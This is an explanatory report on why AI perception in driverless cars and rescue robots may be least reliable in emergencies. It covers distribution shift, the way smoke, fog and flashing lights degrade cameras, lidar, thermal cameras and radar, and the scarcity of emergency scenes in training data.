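# Is AI perception least reliable in the emergencies it is deployed for?

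## What would it mean for AI perception to be worst in an emergency?

A perception system is a set of sensors and the software that turns their signals into descriptions of the surroundings, such as "car ahead, 40 metres". Driverless cars depend on perception systems, as do driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human driver remains responsible, and many of the drones and ground robots that rescue teams send into burning or collapsed buildings. Related software grades storm damage from aerial photographs. Makers and researchers usually summarize a system's quality as an average, such as the share of objects it finds across a large collection of test images or the number of crashes per million miles. Emergencies contribute very little to these averages because they are rare. But a fire or a crash changes what the sensors measure, so a system that is accurate on an ordinary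 street may not be as accurate in an emergency.

Regulators have begun to treat this as a practical problem. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars in July, saying it had documented vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances, or failing to "recognize and respond to" flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Recognising and responding happen in different parts of the system, so a car that never detected a flare needs a different repair from one that detected it and drove on.

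### One camera frame, from light to brakes

Suppose a driverless car comes upon a fire engine parked across its lane at night. (The scores and thresholds in this example are invented.) A camera lens casts an image of the street onto a chip, where millions of light-sensitive cells each record a brightness. The resulting grid of numbers is called a frame, and the camera records a new one a fraction of a second later. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents driving data from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, with ten frames a second from each of eight cameras. Many cars also use radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses.

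Each frame goes to a detector, usually a neural network. Engineers have adjusted its parameters using many images in which people had marked the objects. For every object it reports, the detector produces a box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The fire engine stands side-on with its lights flashing, and the detector labels it "truck" with a confidence of 0.42.

The software then discards any reported object that scores below the detection threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, it discards the fire engine, and no later stage receives any trace of it. Engineers could keep the fire engine by lowering the threshold to 0.4, but they would also keep more shadows and reflections, and a car that brakes hard for reflections is dangerous too. The miss rate, the share of objects present that the system fails to report, therefore depends on both the threshold and the detector.

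A tracker then links detections from successive frames into one object with a position and a speed. It typically waits for several detections before it confirms an object, and it can bridge a short gap, so one missed frame seldom matters. Liu and Feng (2024) make this point about misclassified objects in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*: an error in a single frame may be harmless, but a run of them is not. The likelihood of a run depends on whether the errors are independent. With a 30% miss rate and independent errors, the chance of missing an object in five consecutive frames (half a second at Waymo's frame rate) is about 0.24%. But smoke that hides a person in one frame is still there a tenth of a second later. If a miss in one frame always means a miss in all five, the chance is still 30% and the tracker doesn't reduce it.

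Last, planning software chooses what to do with the list of tracked objects, and control software works the brakes and steering. No default action is safe in every situation. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes cars that brake without warning and get hit from behind, and others that wait so long to choose a manoeuvre that they hold up firefighters. Not every system separates these stages so clearly. Xu and colleagues describe a turn in research towards "end-to-end" models, which map raw sensor data directly to driving actions. With these models, it is harder to establish whether a bad manoeuvre began with a bad detection, because the model need not produce a list of objects to inspect.

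### Unfamiliar data

A detector works best on images like those it was trained on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a detector trained mostly on upright pedestrians in daylight may be used after an earthquake, when people are lying in the street or sitting under blankets, grey with dust. An out-of-distribution input is an individual input unlike those in training, such as an overturned lorry with its axles towards the camera. Distribution shift can occur without such inputs. During a power cut, each unlit street may resemble some training image, but unlit streets go from a small part of what the cameras record to nearly all of it, so a weakness on those images that used to have little effect now affects nearly everything the detector processes.

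The operational design domain is the set of road, weather and light conditions for which engineers designed a system. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) uses the definition in the industry standard ISO 34501, which covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as well as the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. Engineers specify this domain, so it need not match the training distribution, which depends on the data the system learned from. A crash on a dry road at noon can be well within the design domain but very different from anything in the detector's training data. Wildfire smoke can put a car outside its domain halfway through a trip.

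The definition on paper matters because developers use it to decide what to test. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) lists the usual headings as road types, traffic conditions, environmental factors and geographical limits. Emergencies have no heading of their own. Developers can still add them, but a domain defined by roads and weather may include a street where a fire breaks out even if no one has considered what the car should do about the fire.

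### When the shift arrives with the emergency

Crisis-correlated shift is distribution shift that tends to occur during emergencies because the emergency causes it. Plenty of other distribution shift is unrelated to danger. When a supplier changes the camera chip or trees lose their leaves, for example, errors rise a little in emergencies and ordinary operation alike. Crisis-correlated shift should instead make the miss rate higher in emergencies than in ordinary operation. If it is much higher, the system is least reliable when a miss does the most harm.

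In a hypothetical example, a system processes a million inputs with one object in each, and 0.1% of the inputs come from emergencies. The system misses 1% of objects in ordinary operation and 30% in emergencies, and a miss in an emergency does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary miss.

| | Inputs | Miss rate | Misses | Harm per miss | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | 999,000 | 1% | 9,990 | 1 | 9,990 |
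| Emergency | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 100 | 30,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1.03% | 10,290 | | 39,990 |

The average miss rate is 1.03%, almost exactly what it would be if there were no emergencies. Yet emergencies account for 75% of the expected harm. If the miss rate were 1% in both conditions, they would account for about 9%, purely because the stakes are higher. The rest of their share comes from the higher miss rate in emergencies.

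A team that ranks its models by average accuracy can pick the more harmful one. With the same numbers, halving the ordinary miss rate lowers the average from 1.03% to 0.53% but removes only about an eighth of the harm. Halving the emergency miss rate instead removes three eighths of the harm, though the average falls only to 1.01%.

All this follows from made-up inputs, and real systems could have a much smaller gap or none. *Siamese Network with Dual Attention for EEG-Driven Social Learning* (2025), a paper on long-tail driving, states that out-of-distribution inputs cause a disproportionate share of severe failures, and cites cases such as an undetected jaywalker and a misread articulated bus. Such cases make the pattern plausible, but they don't establish the 30% figure.

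### Four routes from emergency to error

An emergency can destroy the signal a model needs. Dense smoke may let so little light from a person reach the camera that the frame contains no usable trace of them (how smoke does this depends on the sensor and its wavelength). This is information loss, a degradation so severe that no model could recover the answer. More training data would not help, though a different kind of sensor might.

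An emergency can also leave the signal intact but make familiar things look different. A car on its roof, a house with its front wall gone and a firefighter in a helmet and breathing mask are all clearly visible, and a person would recognize them at a glance. A detector trained on few such images may score them below its detection threshold and miss them. Of the four routes, this is the one that more training data is most likely to help with.

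Other things look much the same in an emergency but change their meaning. After a power cut, a detector can correctly label a dark traffic light as a traffic light, but at many American junctions drivers must now treat the crossing as an all-way stop. Cones may close a lane whose painted markings still show it as open, and a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. Whether a mistake in these cases counts as one of perception or planning depends partly on whether the system has a category for "lane closed" or only for "cone". In November 2026 California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the company connected the stoppage with "recent freeway construction zone encounters". Roadworks are not an emergency, but they rearrange a road by the same means. The company's phrase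 could describe cars that failed to detect the cones or cars that detected them and misjudged what they meant.

Finally, the emergency can damage or dirty the equipment itself. Soot and mud settle on a lens and stay there after the air has cleared. Falling debris can crack a housing. Less obviously, a knock can turn a camera slightly on its mount. Software locates objects on the road using stored figures for each camera's position and angle relative to the vehicle. If the camera turns two degrees sideways, an object 40 metres ahead appears about 1.4 metres to one side of its true position, close to half the width of a lane. The system then reports the wrong position, even though the detector found the object with high confidence.

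A single house fire can combine all of these sources of error, with smoke in the air, masked firefighters, a hose across a lane that is officially open, and soot on the glass. This makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them caused a given error.

### Why the training data contain so few emergencies

Most driving is uneventful. Xu and colleagues ran an automated search over 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's recent driving logs for rare and difficult ("long-tail") scenes. The search flagged 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. Emergencies are rarer still, since most of the long-tail categories cover situations such as awkward junctions, cyclists, debris and cars that cut in. The category closest to an emergency is "special vehicles".

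This type of search may well also collect too few of the scenes on which perception does worst. Its criteria relied on labels that software had already attached to the logs, including the results of detection and tracking. If that software missed a fire engine, a rule that looks for special vehicles would not find it, and the scene may never reach the reviewers. People did pick out some challenging scenes by hand, which offsets this problem to an unknown degree.

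Even night driving is rare in some datasets. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) measures rarity against nuScenes, a widely used public driving dataset. Because 88% of the reference scenes were recorded in daytime, the paper counts night driving as a rare, or "long-tail", case, along with accidents and road closures.

Liu and Feng describe mathematically how rarity hurts learning. A neural network learns in small steps. In each step, the training program uses a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to improve performance. Suppose that ordinary examples add only noise that averages to zero, and that the useful information comes from rare events with probability *p*. Liu and Feng define rarity as *r* = −log₁₀ *p*. They then compare the ordinary estimate with one that sets the contribution of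 the ordinary examples to zero. Both point in the right direction on average, but the ordinary estimate has at least 10^*r* times the variance. For events that make up 0.1% of the data, *r* is 3 and the factor is a thousand. At that frequency, about three in four batches of 256 images contain no emergency.

The theorem's second assumption is that the typical size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether the event is rare. Liu and Feng say both assumptions are there to keep the analysis clean, and they expect the variance to grow sharply even where the assumptions hold only roughly. Their practical figures are perhaps more telling. In safety-critical perception, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the standard methods for rebalancing lopsided data cope with ratios below about a thousand to one. The shortage gets worse as cars get safer,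 because safer cars produce fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

Self-driving car companies face a version of the same bind, which Understanding AI calls a chicken-and-egg problem. A company does not want its cars on public streets until they can handle every situation, but those streets are where unusual situations occur. Staging emergencies is expensive, and police cordons keep data-collection cars away from real ones.

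None of this proves that models must fail on rare scenes. Liu and Feng point out that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours. Most have never practised at a burning building, but they manage because they know about fire from elsewhere. Liu and Feng see promise in large vision-language models for a similar reason. These models learn from huge collections of images and text, so they can learn about fire engines from photographs that weren't taken from cars. How far this makes up for missing driving data has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the rarity of a scene alone.

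Rarity does not excuse a failure either, because an event that is rare for one car happens routinely across a fleet. Something that fills 0.03% of the distance still comes to around 2,000 miles in a log of 6.4 million. The Waymo figures therefore need not contradict NHTSA's statement in its letter that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

### Three claims in one

To call perception "least reliable in emergencies" is to run together three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

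One meaning is that errors rise in emergencies. Testing this requires comparing a system's miss rates in emergencies and in ordinary conditions, at the same threshold and over comparable objects, with an independent record of what was really there (which is itself hard to obtain). Incident reports don't provide enough data for this. NHTSA refers to "multiple instances" of interference, but calculating a rate also requires the number of emergency scenes that cars passed without trouble. Hard simulated tests also fall short. In *OpenLongTail* (2026), two versions of Alpamayo, an Nvidia driving model, collided in 58.8% and 61.1% of simulated long-tail events, which included work zones and uncommon vehicles. But the results don't include a matching rate for ordinary driving, and a collision can start in planning as easily as in perception. Category scores such as 33.3%, 50% and 100% also suggest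 that each category had only a handful of scenes.

A separate claim is that distribution shift causes the rise in errors. Errors might instead rise because the task is harder: a person half buried in rubble is difficult for any observer to find, and dense enough smoke leaves nothing in the image to detect. One test is to train the system on emergency data and see whether the gap closes, while training a copy on the same amount of extra ordinary data to rule out quantity as the reason for any improvement. *OpenLongTail* could support such a comparison because it tests extra training on rare scenes against extra training on randomly chosen ones. If the gap remains after training on plenty of emergency data, information loss or the difficulty of the task becomes the more likely explanation. Comparisons also have to hold other conditions constant. If crashes are more common at night and cameras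 do worse at night, the miss rate will be higher at crash scenes even if the crash itself changed nothing in the image, so crash scenes should be compared with the same kind of road at the same hour.

The claim most relevant to deciding whether to use these systems is that they do worse in emergencies than the available alternative. Testing it requires comparing them with whoever or whatever would otherwise do the job, in the same conditions. For cars, the usual comparison is with a person. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver. A system could meet that standard on average but fall short of it at every fire. If the invented example also included a human driver who missed 2% of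 objects in ordinary traffic and 5% in emergencies, the driver would miss nearly twice as many objects as the machine overall, 20,030 against 10,290, but the machine would do 60% more harm.

Published safety records mostly measure average performance. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). That is strong evidence about driving as a whole, but it does not isolate emergencies. It also leaves out some of the harm in question, because a car that holds up an ambulance for three minutes has not crashed. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis may reduce many of the risks of human driving but also cause new disruption for emergency crews.

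The comparison can also favour the machine where it performs poorly. People are bad at seeing through smoke too. A thermal camera with detection software that missed half the people in a smoke-filled room would have a very high miss rate by the standards of a clear street, but a fire crew should still want it if they would miss nearly everyone by eye.

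## What do smoke, dust and fog do to each kind of sensor?

Smoke, dust and fog are clouds of small particles that weaken light by absorbing some of it and scattering some in other directions. Physicists call the combined loss extinction. Soot mostly absorbs light, while water droplets absorb hardly any visible light and weaken it almost entirely by scattering. Scattering keeps some of the light from an object from reaching a camera's lens. It also sends stray light from headlights, lamps or the sky into the lens, which adds a grey haze to the picture.

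How much smoke, dust or fog weakens a wave depends on the size of the particles relative to the wavelength. Particles much larger than the wavelength block it about as much as they block shorter ones, so a slightly longer wavelength helps little. A longer wavelength helps much more when the particles are much smaller than the wavelength, because scattering then falls with the fourth power of the wavelength and absorption roughly halves each time the wavelength doubles.

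Airborne particles generally interfere less with a sensor when they are much smaller than the wavelength it uses. Visible light has a wavelength of about half a micrometre (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). Lidars use infrared light at roughly 0.9 or 1.5 micrometres, thermal cameras record the heat radiation that objects give off at 8 to 14 micrometres, and car radar works at about 4 millimetres. Soot consists of loose clusters of spherules, each a few hundredths of a micrometre across, so a thermal camera works much better in it than an ordinary camera does. The thermal camera's advantage is much smaller in fog, because fog droplets are often around 10 micrometres across, close to the wavelength it records. *FIReStereo* (2024), which presents a dataset for drones that fly in forests, describes thermal cameras as well suited to smoke, dust and darkness alike, but their advantage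 in dust should shrink as the particles get coarser. Soot, fog and dust particles are all tiny compared with radar's wavelength, but raindrops and drops of hose spray are not, at a millimetre or more across.

### The extinction law

Each thin slice of a uniform cloud removes the same fraction of the light that enters it. After a distance *R*, the share that remains is exp(−*sR*), where *s* is the extinction coefficient, measured per metre. Image contrast also shrinks as exp(−*sR*), because the cloud dims a bright object and its dark background by the same factor and adds the same amount of scattered light to both. A lidar pulse crosses the cloud twice, out and back, so its echo shrinks as exp(−2*sR*).

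In smoke with *s* = 1 per metre, a camera viewing an object 5 metres away keeps exp(−5), or about 0.7%, of the contrast. A lidar keeps exp(−10), or about 0.005%, of its signal, before the ordinary loss from the echo spreading out on its way back. *Quality Cost A\* Path Planning for Multi-Sensor Fusion in Corridor Smoke Scenarios* uses the standard figure of 8.7 square metres of extinction per gram of soot, which puts *s* = 1 at only about 0.11 grams of soot per cubic metre of air.

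Fog on a road is usually thinner than the smoke. Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, measured a density of 0.21 to 0.22 per metre in heavy fog on a Korean test track. An object loses about as much contrast across 23 metres of that fog as across 5 metres of the smoke.

The law also gives a rough boundary between images that are only unfamiliar to a detector and images that have lost the information it needs. Many cameras record brightness in 256 steps. Suppose a white stripe and a black one are 255 steps apart in clean air. Behind 2 metres of the same smoke, they are still about 35 steps apart. The image looks nothing like a clear photograph, but it has plenty of contrast for training a detector. Behind 5 metres, the stripes are fewer than 2 steps apart, a difference easily lost in camera noise. Averaging many frames would help recover the stripes if the smoke stayed still.

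### Eleven instruments in fire smoke

Joseph Starr and Brian Lattimer of Virginia Tech published a direct comparison of navigation sensors in 2014. They tested two thermal cameras, two visible-light cameras, two sonars, a radar, two lidars, a night-vision device and a Kinect, Microsoft's depth sensor, which projects a pattern of infrared dots and measures how objects distort it. In one set of tests the smoke was thick but fairly cool, with visibility dropping below 1 metre and temperatures under 100 °C. In the other it was thin but hot, above 250 °C with more than 5 metres of visibility. The design separates what particles do to a sensor from what heat and firelight do. Kim (2014), in *Autonomous Navigation, Perception and Probabilistic Fire Location for an Intelligent Firefighting Robot*, a dissertation from the same laboratory, tabulates the results:

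| Instrument | Thin, hot smoke | Dense smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Works | Weakens at 8 m visibility, fails at 1 m |
| Lidar | Works | Weakens at 4 m, fails at 1 m |
| Night vision | Firelight swamps it | Fails at about 4 m |
| Kinect | Firelight swamps it | Poor even above 8 m |
| Sonar | Weakens as temperature changes | Weakens somewhat as temperature changes |
| Thermal camera | Works | Works |
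| Radar | Works | Works |

Starr and Lattimer filled a room and a hallway with smoke and tried to locate objects inside. Lidar distances became unreliable once visibility fell below 4 metres. Radar distances stayed within 1% of the true value however thick the smoke was. Distances estimated by comparing the views from a pair of thermal cameras stayed within 10%. Starr's later dissertation, *Rangefinding in Fire Smoke Environments* (2016), reports that the same method failed with ordinary cameras in dense smoke.

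Starr and Lattimer tested only one or two instruments of each kind, and those are now more than a decade old. A trial with newer equipment produced much the same ranking of sensors. Ladstaedter, Schraml and Studnicka (2023), in *Multi-Sensor Visibility Study based on a Hot Smoke Experiment in a Tunnel*, burned a car tyre with petrol and diesel in an Austrian test tunnel. They placed ten targets between 15 and 66 metres from a camera, a lidar, a thermal camera and a radar. In the first of two burns, the lidar lost the farthest target and then, within three minutes, the nearest.

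### Cameras and lidar

In the tunnel, the lidar reached about 5 metres further than the camera in the first burn and failed slightly earlier in the second. Lidar light crosses the smoke twice, so the lidar should have failed well before the camera, and its wavelength probably explains much of why it didn't. At 1.5 micrometres, soot should absorb only about two fifths as much light as it does at red wavelengths, which nearly offsets the effect of the second crossing. A lidar also supplies its own light and can detect a very faint echo, whereas a camera image becomes useless once contrast drops to a few per cent.

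Lidar has a problem that cameras don't, because smoke itself returns an echo. With *s* = 1 per metre, the cloud weakens an echo from a wall 5 metres away about 3,000 times more than an echo from smoke 1 metre away. Smoke reflects far less than a wall, but its echo can still easily be the stronger of the two, and the lidar then reports a surface in mid-air. Better lidars record several echoes from each pulse, so software can discard the earlier ones and keep the last. Ladstaedter and colleagues could often recover targets behind smoke this way, but the range increased only slightly and the filtering worked only up to a certain smoke density.

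The lidar returns left after filtering can still cause detection errors. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) describes how smoke, rain and airborne particles leave fewer valid returns and change how they are spread in space, which is distribution shift for any model trained on clean scans. On Lee's foggy track, a lidar detector sometimes missed the car ahead and sometimes reported an object where there was only a clump of fog echoes, and its confidence scores didn't indicate either error.

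### Thermal cameras, radar and sonar

If absorption by soot is inversely proportional to wavelength, smoke with *s* = 1 for visible light has an *s* of about 0.06 at 10 micrometres, and a thermal camera keeps about 73% of the contrast across 5 metres. This estimate is rough because the optical properties of soot also change with wavelength, but the tunnel results agree with it qualitatively. During the second burn, Ladstaedter and colleagues measured contrast on a scale where about 5 is the least the eye can make out. With the ordinary camera, the target's contrast was 19 at 15 metres and less than 2 at 32 metres. With the thermal camera, it was 40 at 15 metres and 19 at 60 metres. However, the thermal camera's targets were discs heated to about 40 °C, and a cold obstacle would have stood out less.

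Heat is the thermal camera's main weakness. Particles that absorb heat radiation also emit it, so hot smoke glows in the picture. The tunnel's ventilation carried smoke away from the sensors and let it cool before it entered the thermal camera's view, but flames and hot plumes still briefly blinded the camera when they passed directly in front of it. Steam can also block the view, because its droplets can be as large as the wavelength and water absorbs strongly in the band the camera uses. After firefighters turn a hose on a fire, a thermal camera can therefore have more trouble seeing through the steam than it had with the smoke. Vapour also temporarily reduced the number of targets visible to the ordinary camera from ten to about four when the crew put out the second tyre.

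Smoke is nearly transparent to radar. Thick steam mixed with soot removes roughly a tenth of a 79-gigahertz signal (the band car radars use) per metre of travel. An object 5 metres away would still return about a third of what it returns in clean air, compared with 0.005% for the lidar in the example. Higher frequencies give sharper images but lose more in steam. *Demonstration of Millimeter Wave Radar Sensing in Fire and Smoky Environments* (2025) tested radar at 75 to 110 gigahertz in standardised smoke and flames. It also checked the radar images for false features, since flame and smoke can disturb the timing of the waves that software uses to build the image.

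Radar captures less detail than lidar. The tunnel radar could not separate objects less than about 3 degrees apart, compared with 0.04 degrees for the lidar. At 40 metres, 3 degrees is about 2 metres, so two people side by side merge into one. Radar does measure speed directly, and it detected firefighters walking 26 and 36 metres away when the camera image showed practically nothing. But the operators could not run it during the thickest smoke of the first burn, so its good record there omits the conditions of most interest.

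Smoke particles don't affect sonar, because they are far smaller than its wavelength of several millimetres. However, heat distorts its distance measurements, which are calculated from an echo's delay and the speed of sound. Sound travels at 343 metres per second at room temperature and about 460 in gas at 250 °C. In gas that hot, a sonar calibrated for room temperature would place a wall 5 metres away at about 3.7 metres. A thermometer could correct this in evenly heated air, but a burning room has cool air near the floor and very hot gas at the ceiling. Even so, the thesis *Development of a sonar system to assist firefighter navigation* proposes adding sonar to firefighters' existing tools because it could work through flame.

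### Object detectors in real bad weather

A weaker signal doesn't necessarily mean more missed objects, since a good detector may not need all the contrast available in clear conditions. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and tested them on real images from ACDC, a mostly Swiss one. They scored the detectors by mAP50, which combines misses and false alarms across all detection thresholds. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the hand-drawn one well enough. Compared with clear daylight, the score fell by 0 to 3% in fog, 16 to 24% in snow, 19 to 35% in rain and 50 to 63% at night.

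The fog result can still fit the extinction law, because fog that people still drive in is mostly thin. With visibility of 200 metres, an object 30 metres away keeps about 64% of its contrast. The night result is large enough to worry about, and the underlying miss rates are worse than the percentages suggest. One of the detectors, Faster R-CNN, missed 41% of people in clear daylight and 61% at night.

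Mahin and colleagues attribute the whole fall to conditions, which is too strong a claim because they tested no clear-weather images from ACDC. The figures therefore mix the effects of weather and darkness with those of a change of country and camera. Some counts are also very small. The night images contain 22 trucks and 57 buses, and all five detectors scored higher on buses in fog than in clear daylight, a result based on 23 buses. The results for cars and people are more reliable, with scores at night down by 22 to 34% for cars and 35 to 49% for people.

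### How much comes back

Retraining can make up for unfamiliar images but not for information loss, so the share of accuracy it recovers helps to tell them apart.

Some of the objects a detector misses are already in its output with scores just below the threshold, so lowering the threshold can recover them without retraining. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) adjusted only a detector's threshold, aiming to miss no more than 20% of objects. On DAWN, a collection of about a thousand real traffic photographs, a single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand reduced the miss rate to about 19% in each, with between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image.

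Correcting for darkness produced far more false alarms. On BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Lowering the threshold to bring misses back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, more than any car could brake for. The detector had given the missed objects some score, but those scores barely differed from the ones it gave shadows and reflections.

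*FR-DETR* (2026) compares the three usual options for engineers who do retrain: train the detector directly on degraded images, clean up each image before a standard detector receives it, or train the clean-up and the detector together. Of the results Taylor and colleagues list for such methods, the most encouraging is from Li and colleagues' DA-Detect, which raised a detector's score in artificial fog from 23.4 to 42.3 without any labelled foggy images. A detector trained with those labels reached 45.6, so DA-Detect closed about 85% of the gap. Most of the avoidable loss in that fog therefore came from the detector's unfamiliarity with it.

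But a formula added the fog to clear daytime photographs, spreading it evenly and hiding little. Gains in real fog are smaller. Liu and colleagues' method, which learns to adjust each image before detection, raised the score on real hazy scenes from 28.8 to 37.1. An ordinary detector trained on the same data reached 30.8. Neither result comes with a score for the same streets in clear air, so we don't know how much of the original loss the method recovered.

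The evidence for information loss is clearer in dense smoke. In *AF-RLIO* (2025), a robot drove outdoors through thick smoke from generators while software estimated its position from sensor data. The estimates from FAST-LIO2, which relies on lidar, went wrong as soon as the robot entered the smoke, and their average error was 12.8 metres. Three methods that used radar had average errors between 0.55 and 0.67 metres. FAST-LIO2 calculates position from geometry and is not trained on data, so unfamiliar data cannot explain its failure. The lidar echoes it needed were missing or false, and radar, which has a longer wavelength, supplied the information that lidar could not.

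Other recent trials had similar results, with less precise numbers. *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (2026) found that lidar positioning in a tunnel got steadily worse from clean air to light to dense smoke. In *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (2026), a robot recorded a route by lidar on a clear day and later retraced it by radar through a 20-by-20-metre patch of chemical smoke. The smoke badly degraded the lidar but did not affect the radar. It also prevented the usual method of getting a reference position from working, so the researchers could only line up the two paths afterwards and compare them.

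These trials measured whether a robot could determine its own position, not whether it could detect a person on the floor, which is harder for a radar with coarse resolution. Artificial smoke is also a doubtful substitute for smoke from a real fire. Ladstaedter and colleagues concluded from preliminary tests that cold smoke could not reproduce a real fire, because the particles differ and hot smoke rises and spreads unevenly.

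Most of the evidence that fusion helps a robot detect objects, rather than work out its own position, comes from simulation. Lee cites a 20% gain in detection accuracy in simulated fog for L4DR, a system that combines lidar with a radar that also measures height. The survey *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) describes an experiment that imitated smoke by deleting some of the lidar scans. That tests whether a system can work when lidar scans are missing, but real smoke also fills the scans with false surfaces, which the system has to recognise before it can ignore them.

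### What a firefighter can see

The same law applies to an unaided firefighter's sight as to an ordinary camera. For objects that reflect light rather than emit it, fire engineers estimate visibility as 3/*s*, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. That gives 3 metres in the example smoke. In Starr and Lattimer's densest smoke, visibility was under a metre, so a person could not see their own boots. CityLab's *New Firefighting Tech Could Save Lives, Scare the Heck out of People* (2013) reports that thick smoke often cuts visibility in burning buildings to zero, and that crews have used thermal sensors for decades to find hot spots behind walls and people who are trapped or unconscious. It dates the first successful rescue with thermal imaging to a New York fire in 1988.

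At one point in the tunnel trial, a firefighter about 37 metres away was plainly visible on the thermal camera but invisible on the ordinary camera beside it. Ladstaedter and colleagues could track people with the thermal camera over the full 70 metres. As a rule of thumb, they say, lidar reaches only a little further through smoke than the human eye. *Enhancing emergency operations with sensor fusion and AI* (Carlsson and Grahovic, 2025) proposes a system for emergency crews that combines lidar with thermal imaging. In thick smoke, such a system would have to rely mostly on the thermal camera.

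The tunnel tests did not include a search for casualties, though, and seeing farther does not guarantee a better search. Thermal images can also be misleading. The metal target boards hardly showed up until the fire warmed them, because they were at the same temperature as the tunnel. The bare metal frame on one board reflected so much heat that the team covered it with tape before the second burn.

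Reflections of this kind also misled Kim's firefighting robot. Its first program used simple thresholds to find hot regions and sometimes chose a wrong heading. Kim then trained a classifier to use the brightness and texture of thermal images to tell fire and smoke from their reflections and from other hot objects. It classified 93.2% of cases correctly on images it had not trained on. The thermal camera had still detected the fire through the smoke, and better software was enough to correct most of the mistakes.

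## Do flashing lights and reflective gear hide emergency scenes from driver assistance?

Emergency crews use flashing lamps on their vehicles and reflective strips on their clothes so that drivers notice them from far away. But these also make familiar objects look unlike most training images, and at night a bright lamp can wash out part of the camera image. In controlled tests, lamps or strips made some detectors and some cars on sale perform worse. The evidence that flashing lights caused any real crash is much weaker.

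### Confidence that follows the lamp

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed cars with emergency lights on their roofs and measured how confident object detectors were that each was a car. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, a system from an unnamed manufacturer and five dashcams with driver-assistance functions, all only as cameras. They then ran the footage through four freely available detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs.

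In the main test, the Tesla's camera filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds, with the lights off for the first half and flashing blue and red for the second. Detection confidence stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. It fluctuated once they were on, falling below 0.4 with three of the detectors. A system with a detection threshold of 0.5 would discard the detection in those frames. In a longer recording, SSD's confidence was 0.98 in a frame from the lights-off half and 0.03 in one from the lights-on half, but this doesn't show that confidence collapsed from one frame to the next.

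To check whether the lamp's flashing caused the swings, the researchers used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into the frequencies it contains. With a blue lamp flashing, the confidence of all four detectors had a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second, which disappeared when the lamp was off. A light sensor pointed at a blue lamp in the laboratory recorded a peak at the same frequency, and the same peak appeared in a later test of Faster R-CNN on white, silver, yellow and red cars. This is strong evidence that the flashing causes the swings, since little else in the scene would repeat every 0.77 seconds.

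The rhythm also makes the missed frames cluster together. If confidence falls below the threshold for a fifth of each cycle, a system using a camera that records 24 frames a second will miss the car for about four frames in a row each cycle.

Feldman and colleagues added three common trackers to Faster R-CNN, and the dips in its confidence remained. A tracker doesn't raise the detector's confidence in what is in the frame. However, the published plots show confidence over time, not how often or for how long a tracker lost the car. Many trackers can carry an object through four missing frames, so a complete system might still have kept tracking the car.

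### Darkness, distance and the choice of lamp

To test the effect of darkness, the team placed a phone camera 5 metres from a grey Ford Fiesta and recorded ten videos, 15 minutes apart, as daylight faded. With the lamp flashing, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence score fell from 0.95 in the brightest light to 0.59 in complete darkness. With the lamp off, confidence stayed high even in the dark, so the drop required both darkness and flashing. Even 0.59 would pass a threshold of 0.5, so the effect was milder here than in the Tesla footage.

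The choice of lamp also made a large difference, so a detector that passes a test with one lamp can fail with another. The team filmed seven flash patterns from each of two light sets, one blue and one red-blue. With the blue set, Faster R-CNN found the car in about 90% of frames even at a threshold of 0.9. With the red-blue set, about 20% of frames scored below 0.4. The two sets were different products, so their brightness or flash patterns may explain the gap. Colour is probably not the reason, because blue, yellow and red lights all widened the range of scores in a separate test, with no clear difference between them.

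Slower camera shutter speeds made the swings larger, and higher light sensitivity made them smaller. Changing the frame rate between 24 and 120 frames per second made no difference.

In another series of recordings, the detector's average confidence was highest with the car 10 metres away. At shorter distances the lamp saturated the image, and at longer ones its glare covered the car. In the worst frames at 3 and 30 metres, the detector found no car. But 30 metres was the longest distance tested, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) needs about 65 metres to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road. The experiments therefore leave out the distances at which a car on a motorway would have to detect a fire engine in time to stop.

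### Retraining with painted-on lights

Crews switch on their lights because there is an emergency, so the lights are a clear case of crisis-correlated shift. Flashing lights are also scarce in training data. Feldman and colleagues found no comprehensive dataset of pictures of emergency vehicles with their lights on at night. BDD100K has 100,000 driving images but lacks such scenes.

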